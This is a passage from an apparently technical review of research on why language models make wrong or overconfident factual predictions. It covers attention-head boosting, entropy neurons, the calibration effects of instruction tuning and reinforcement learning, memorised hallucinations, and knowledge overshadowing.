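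The study examined attention heads, which are the separate units of an attention block, and individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each of these adds a vector to the hidden state, and the readout can turn that vector into a contribution to every token's logit. A component counts as reliable on a task if it favours the right answer over the other three at least 70% of the time. Most components that met this threshold did so on only one of the four tasks. In CodeLlama-7b, one head out of 1,024 was almost 100% accurate on all four, slightly better than the whole model's average of 96%.

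Rai and colleagues then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. To see how this can work, suppose three reliable heads each add 2 to the right token's logit, while ten faulty heads each add 0.8 to a rival's. The rival leads by 8 to 6. Doubling the output of the reliable heads raises the right token's total to 12, above the rival's 8.

In GPT-2 XL, boosting ten heads raised accuracy on both three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect, so the heads were not just adding brackets to every answer. GPT-2 Small was an exception and still failed on four brackets with 60 heads boosted.

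The researchers chose the heads on training examples, then tested them on new prompts without using those prompts' answers. This is better evidence of suppressed ability than an edit that promotes an answer already known to be right. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy to about 100%, which suggests that the model has more than one usable route to the answer.

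The method may not transfer well to factual questions. The bracket prompts are artificial and very similar, so one head can be useful on all of them, but every factual question has its own subject and answer. The gains were smaller in arithmetic, which needs more varied answers. Multiplication accuracy rose from 14% to 35% in Pythia-6.9b and from 74% to 80% in Llama3-8b, and GPT-2 XL remained at 0% on addition and subtraction. Rai and colleagues also assume that a model largely adds up separate contributions, so they could miss components that work by suppressing others.

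### Recall against copying

Suppression was important in an earlier experiment that set a stored fact against a false statement in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) told models that Google had developed the iPhone, then had them complete the same sentence. A model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small gave the true answer in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in 30%.

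In GPT-2, two attention heads in the last layers did the most to favour the true answer. They attended to the copied word and lowered its logit, without a corresponding increase in the true answer's logit. Multiplying these heads' attention to the copied word by five raised the share of true answers to about 50%. Changing three attention values in Pythia had a similar effect.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in both models but found several limits. The original data should have contained only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met that condition for GPT-2. Many prompts also contained a clue to the true answer, because product names such as "Honda Aviator" begin with the company's name. After the edit, the true answer won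 mainly in categories where such names are common, such as cars and computers.

The edit was much less effective in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the main copying head or boosting two heads that favoured the fact raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that this model may use more heads for this task, or that the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

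In GPT-2, rewording the prompt had as large an effect as the edit. Replacing the repeated sentence with a direct question raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50% without any edit, although the two sets of prompts were not identical. Adding the edit raised the reported share to 94%, but that figure excludes the more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts on which the model then gave neither answer. Across all the prompts, the share was only 64%. Lowering one wrong answer's score often lets a third answer win, which may also be why Ruscio and Thompson recovered so few failures by lowering the rival's score.

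The experiment shows that a competing process can make a model give a wrong answer even when the model can complete the fact correctly. But ordinary trivia questions do not contain the wrong answer, so we cannot use these percentages to estimate how often the same competition causes errors on those questions.

### Neurons that change confidence

A model can also become more or less confident without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this happens, through a small group of neurons in the last layer called entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 in its hidden state.

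Entropy neurons act through normalization. Suppose the part of the hidden state that the readout uses has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4, making the total length 5. Normalization then scales the whole vector to its standard length, which leaves the useful part three fifths as large as it would have been without the neuron. All gaps between logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a temperature of about 1.67. In the cathedral example, "Mos" would still be more probable than "Saint", but by a factor of 1.16 instead of 1.28.

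To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the effect on the model's predictions, with and without allowing the normalization to respond. Allowing it to respond made a large difference for six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

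One of these neurons lowers GPT-2 Small's confidence when the model repeats a passage. The researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which normally makes its predictions in the second half very confident. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the penalty for confident wrong ones.

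A change in such neurons could therefore turn a low-confidence error into a high-confidence one without changing the token that greedy decoding chooses. These tests show that a model's confidence and its choice of token can have partly separate causes. They used general text, not factual questions, so they do not show how many confident factual errors arise from such changes.

The same study found token frequency neurons, which can change the ranking of tokens by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Pythia 410M, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. One of these neurons in the model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings its predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens.

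## Comparisons of training stages and training data

To study how training makes the wrong token more likely than the right one, researchers compare versions of a model before and after a training stage, or train models on text whose contents they control. Editing a finished model does not reveal how training produced the error.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Yeom and colleagues attribute the growth of confident errors to instruction tuning. Their main evidence is the average probability of the wrong token in first-token selection failures. In tuned models, this probability rises with model size, reaching 0.49 in the largest Llama model and 0.57 in the largest Qwen model. In base models, it rises only slightly, from 0.26 in the 1B Llama model to 0.33 in the 70B, and from 0.27 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.31 in the largest.

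These figures come from the first step of each reply, where the 2B and 4B Qwen base models give a line break more than 90% of the probability. The 0.8B and 9B models often start with a line break too. The right replies can be used to check roughly whether the first step measures the answer, because the right answer should have a high concept mass at the step where the model gives it. By the paper's counts, only 13% to 63% of the right replies from the four small Qwen base models have a concept mass of at least 0.2 at the first step, compared with 78% to 96% for the Llama base models and Qwen2.5-72B. The first step is a fair measure for those last five models but not for the small Qwen ones, so these figures can't be used to compare Qwen base models by size.

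The table compares the five usable pairs. Its last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often a reply is wrong when the right answer has a concept mass of at least 0.2.

| Model | Commitment failures, share of errors: base | Same, tuned | Error rate at concept mass ≥ 0.2: base | Same, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 16% | 61% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 28% | 45% | 39% |
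| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 33% | 38% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 47% | 41% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 41% | 46% | 43% |

Commitment failures make up a growing share of errors in the Llama base models too, so this trend can occur without instruction tuning. When the right answer has substantial support, the error rate is lower after instruction tuning in four of the five pairs.

The concept-mass cut-off also affects whether commitment failures make up a larger share of errors in the base model or the tuned one. At a cut-off of 0.1, they account for 56% of errors in the 70B Llama base model and 54% in the tuned one. At 0.4, the shares are 20% and 37%. The order reverses in the same way for the 72B Qwen pair. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because it pushes middling probabilities towards 0 or 1.

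Tuned models also concentrate their probability on fewer continuations. In multi-token divergences where the first two tokens fit an alias, the average entropy of the second token is 0.67 in the 70B Llama base model and 0.10 in its tuned version. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures are 0.37 and 0.05.

These measurements are good evidence that large tuned models concentrate their probabilities more than base models do. They do little to show that tuning makes a model choose wrong tokens it would otherwise have avoided, because uniform sharpening raises the top token's probability without changing the greedy choice. The two versions' selection failures also come from different sets of questions, so 0.33 and 0.49 are not averages over the same errors.

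### Confident errors on the same questions

In a larger comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave both versions in each of five model pairs the same 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, with greedy decoding. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities, and counts an error as confident if that mean is at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

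| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share of confident replies that are wrong, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

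Confident correct replies also became more common, but by much less, so high confidence is a much weaker sign of a correct answer after tuning. Still, only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors are above the confidence threshold.

A full-sentence reply can also pass the threshold when the model is quite uncertain of the answer itself, because the other tokens raise the geometric mean. In a ten-token reply, if the answer token has a probability of 0.6 and the other nine have probabilities near 1, the geometric mean is about 0.95.

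Huang and colleagues gave the base models a few worked examples before each question, while they gave the tuned models the question in their usual chat format. They also tested three tuned models with the base models' prompts to separate the effect of the prompt format from the effect of tuning.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
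| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper concludes that the changed parameters account for most of the rise in confident errors, but its counts suggest otherwise for Qwen and Llama. Removing the chat format eliminates about two thirds of the increase in Qwen and 85% in Llama, compared with about half in Mistral. The remaining count is still 4 to 14 times the base model's. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper reports 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one table and 924 in another, apparently under the same conditions.

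Huang and colleagues also sampled ten more replies to each question that a model had answered with a confident error. In tuned models, 68% of these errors kept recurring as the same false answer, which they take as a sign that the errors are stable. But they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A token with more than 90% probability is the only candidate under this method, so many of these replies could hardly have come out differently.

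Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. This fall is more informative about how models choose answers, because uniform sharpening cannot cause it. Something else must have changed the replies, possibly the chat format, refusals, or a new order among the candidate answers. In the five usable pairs of Yeom and colleagues, however, accuracy rose by 1 to 7 points after tuning.

### The missing comparison

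Overall accuracy does not show how many individual answers tuning changes. If accuracy stays at 50%, the tuned model may be giving the same answers as before, or tuning may have corrected its answers to a fifth of the questions and made its correct answers to another fifth wrong.

To test whether tuning changes a model's choice or only its confidence, one would give the base and tuned versions the same questions, worked examples and opening for the reply, such as "Answer:", so that both choose an answer at the same step, and then compare their chosen tokens on each question. If the tuned model chooses the same wrong token with a higher probability, tuning has changed only its confidence. If the base model chose the right token and the tuned model does not, tuning has changed the choice, and the concept mass in both versions would show whether the right answer lost mass or a rival gained it.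 One would also need to count the questions that the base model got wrong and the tuned model gets right.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Lowering the base model's temperature until its average entropy matches the tuned model's would show how many confident errors sharpening alone produces. Repeating the test in the chat format would show how many of the changed answers come from the prompt.

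### Calibration after each training stage

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that training on instructions and human feedback makes them less calibrated, even when accuracy improves.

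*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation of why base models start out calibrated. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives its favoured answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so training should remove the gap, provided the model can predict which answer it is about to give. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but tuned models and base models that reasoned first were not.

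Training for reward has a different optimum from training on the usual loss. If a model cannot tell apart a set of questions where one answer is right 40% of the time, a second 35% and a third 25%, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives the answers exactly those probabilities. If each right answer instead earns one point, answering in those proportions earns an average of 0.345 points per question (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²), while always giving the most likely answer earns 0.40. Training for reward therefore favours putting all the probability on an answer that is wrong 60% of the time, though it is the same answer the model already ranked first.

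*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured how tuning affects calibration in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models. It used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, the error was 0.02 to 0.07 in seven base models and 0.33 to 0.66 in their tuned versions, while accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

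Hu and colleagues then mixed the parameters of each base model with those of its tuned version. For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 42.4% in the base model, 39.8% in the tuned model and 44.3% in a mixture that gave the tuned model a weight of 0.4. The mixture's calibration error was 0.22, against 0.53 for the tuned model. Changing the temperature could have lowered the tuned model's confidence but not raised its accuracy, so the mixture must rank the options differently on some questions. This is some of the best available evidence that tuning reorders answers, and alias splitting is unlikely to explain much of the difference because the options are fixed. However, the results show only the net change in accuracy, and the exam questions often require reasoning.

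Tuning usually has several stages. In supervised training, the model imitates example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and a program or another model scores them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B each way on the same data and found that calibration was good after supervised training but worse after the other two. For TriviaQA, however, the worse reply in each preference pair was an empty string, which teaches the model to prefer the right answer to an empty reply but gives it no example of a wrong answer to avoid.

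*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar difference, with reinforcement learning raising accuracy more than supervised training did but leaving the models overconfident. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already samples, and those already give the final answer a very high probability. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), which tested models that reason before answering, the reinforcement-trained model was poorly calibrated before the reasoning, but its confidence afterwards was the most useful for picking out reliable replies.

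Supervised training looks less harmless in the results of Huang and colleagues. It lowered the entropy of the answers in a series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, and preference training then widened the gaps between logits. The studies' results may differ because training on the right answers to a task encourages calibration on that task, whereas general instruction data mostly teaches a style of reply.

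Huang and colleagues also changed the training objective. In standard preference training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the better and the worse reply widens, so the objective sets no limit on the gap. They capped the gap at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty and trained Mistral-7B over several passes through the data. The capped version made up to 35% fewer confident errors than the standard one, a difference of 850. Since only the objective differed, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of released models. However, the result concerns confidence, and an error can drop out of the count merely because its probability falls below 0.95.

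### Memorised hallucinations

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model new falsehoods. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but training strengthens the whole reply, including the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after claiming that the mountain is in Arizona and then retracting the claim. Because the final answer is right, the reward strengthens the false claim too.

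They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, and separately on as many from QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false claims from reasoning that had led to right answers. For each false claim h, the researchers then calculated a memorisation score:

m(h) = average recall of h after the update − recall of h just before it

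Recall here means choosing the false claim from four options in a multiple-choice question. As a control, the researchers extracted false claims from replies to questions the models had not trained on.

The score averaged 4.8 percentage points for claims rewarded in training and 0.2 for control claims. It was positive for every model on both question sets. The probability of producing the rewarded claims also rose sharply after the update, but the probability of producing the control claims did not, so a general increase in confidence does not explain the result. The claims persisted through a second pass over the data, and a common penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the score by only about half a point.

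Retracting a claim made almost no difference. The scores for retracted and unretracted claims were within 0.2 points of each other in all six models.

Claims from harder questions had higher scores, and the training method may explain why. It samples several replies to a question and measures how many standard deviations each one's reward is from the group's average. A right reply is 2.6 standard deviations above average if it is the only right one in a group of eight, but only 0.4 above if seven are right. Training therefore reinforces a false claim about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only right reply to a hard question as when it appears in one of seven right replies to an easier one.

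Training could plausibly put a wrong answer ahead of a right one in this way, but the experiment does not show that it does. In one version of the test, the correct choice is "None of the above" because the true answer is not among the options. The models may have become more likely to pick one falsehood over others while still preferring the truth. Atmakuru and Goyal also caution that a model that chooses a claim from a list will not necessarily write it unprompted. A better test here would be to ask the original question without answer options, before and after the update, and record the probabilities of the false and true answers.

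### Common associations and rare ones

Pretraining can favour a wrong answer in several ways, all of which are called frequency effects. The wrong name may be common in text generally. The right fact may be rare, so the model learned it weakly or not at all. Or the wrong answer may often appear near the words of the question, as "Toronto" does near "Canada". Removing the direction associated with token frequency from the final hidden state corrected few errors, but this tests only the effect of common names. It doesn't remove associations between the wrong answer and the particular question.

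Models make confident errors more often on rare facts. On PopQA, Huang and colleagues found that such errors peak for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. But models would also be more likely not to know the answers to questions about these subjects.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies associations under controlled conditions and defines overshadowing as a common association displacing a rarer one. In the paper's example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were missing.

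They trained models from scratch on invented sequences of tokens. Each data set contained a common and a rare group of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers. A few distinctive tokens showed which answer was right. After training, the researchers measured how often the model gave the common answer to each group:

R = (rate of the common answer where it is wrong) / (rate of the common answer where it is right)

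For example, if a model gives the common answer to 90% of the prompts where it is right and to 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 0.5. All the training statements were true, so any such error came from how the model combined them.

The researchers changed one factor at a time and found that R rose in proportion to the factor's logarithm:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

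P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and it ranged from 2 to 100. L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", where one token of seven is distinctive, L is 7. S is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The law predicts that each fivefold increase in P adds the same amount to R. With invented numbers, if R is 0.2 when P is 4 and 0.4 when P is 20, it would be 0.6 when P is 100.

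The law can hold only over a limited range, because at a high enough ratio it would predict that the model gives the common answer more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right. The researchers varied each factor separately, so the three formulas also do not describe how the factors combine.

Within those limits, the fit carried over well to existing models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on made-up facts in ordinary language, then predicted their error rates using the constants from the invented sequences. The predictions were off by 8% of the true rate on average. The researchers also compared the open model OLMo with its published training text and found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge. But they consider it an open problem to measure exactly how common a fact is in natural text, so the law gives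 no estimate of how many ordinary errors are due to overshadowing.

A high R does not show that the model had the right answer available. A model that saw the rare statements too few times may never have learned them. The researchers' decoding method, CoDA, gives better evidence on that point. It runs the model a second time with the neglected words hidden and favours tokens that lose probability when those words disappear:

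score(v) = log P(v | full prompt) − log P(v | prompt with the words hidden)

Suppose a model is asked to name a famous African researcher in machine learning. It gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.50 with the full question and 0.60 when "African" is hidden, while the right name gets 0.05 and 0.005. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.83 for "Bengio" and 10 for the right name, so the right name ranks higher by this ratio.

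On two parts of the researchers' own test set, CoDA raised a tuned Llama-2-7B's exact-match rate from 41% to 65% and from 21% to 47%. DoLa, which contrasts layers, reached 54% and 32%. CoDA is not given the right answer, so the gains suggest that in many of these errors the model had the right association but a stronger one displaced it. CoDA considers any token with at least 1% of the top token's probability, so the model may have given the right answer little probability. The test set was built to produce overshadowing, so its rates do not carry over to ordinary questions.

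Overshadowing fits the explanation of weak support at the readout better than alias splitting. It would appear in the question-specific part of the selection margin, where the shared words raise the common answer more than the distinctive word raises the rare one. It may also explain some failures with alternative names, such as Jack Back for David Guetta, if a model falls back on the usual answer for that type of question.

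### Rewards for guessing

The argument of Kalai and colleagues that most tests encourage guessing concerns a different decision, whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with a chance p of being right then pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c/(1 + c)

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so any guess that might be right raises a model's expected score. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

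Training that rewards guessing can turn an abstention into an error without changing how the right and wrong answers rank. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.40, a wrong answer 0.30 and the right one 0.20. Greedy decoding abstains. If training removes the option of abstaining and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the wrong answer rises to 0.50 and the right one to 0.33. Greedy decoding now gives the wrong answer, and the error counts as a commitment failure even though the wrong answer was already more probable than the right one before this training.

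Under the same scoring, a model would still earn the most points on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the cathedral example, if the probabilities reflect the model's chances of being right, the cathedral would earn 0.501 points on average and the answer beginning with "Mos" would earn 0.312. The scoring therefore favours adding up the probabilities of an answer's aliases, and greedy decoding fails to do this for reasons unrelated to abstaining.

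Atmakuru and Goyal's results also suggest that reward does more than increase guessing in general. After training had rewarded a false claim, their models chose "None of the above" less often in questions about that claim, by an average of 7 percentage points. A general incentive to guess would not explain this drop, because there was no consistent drop for the control claims.
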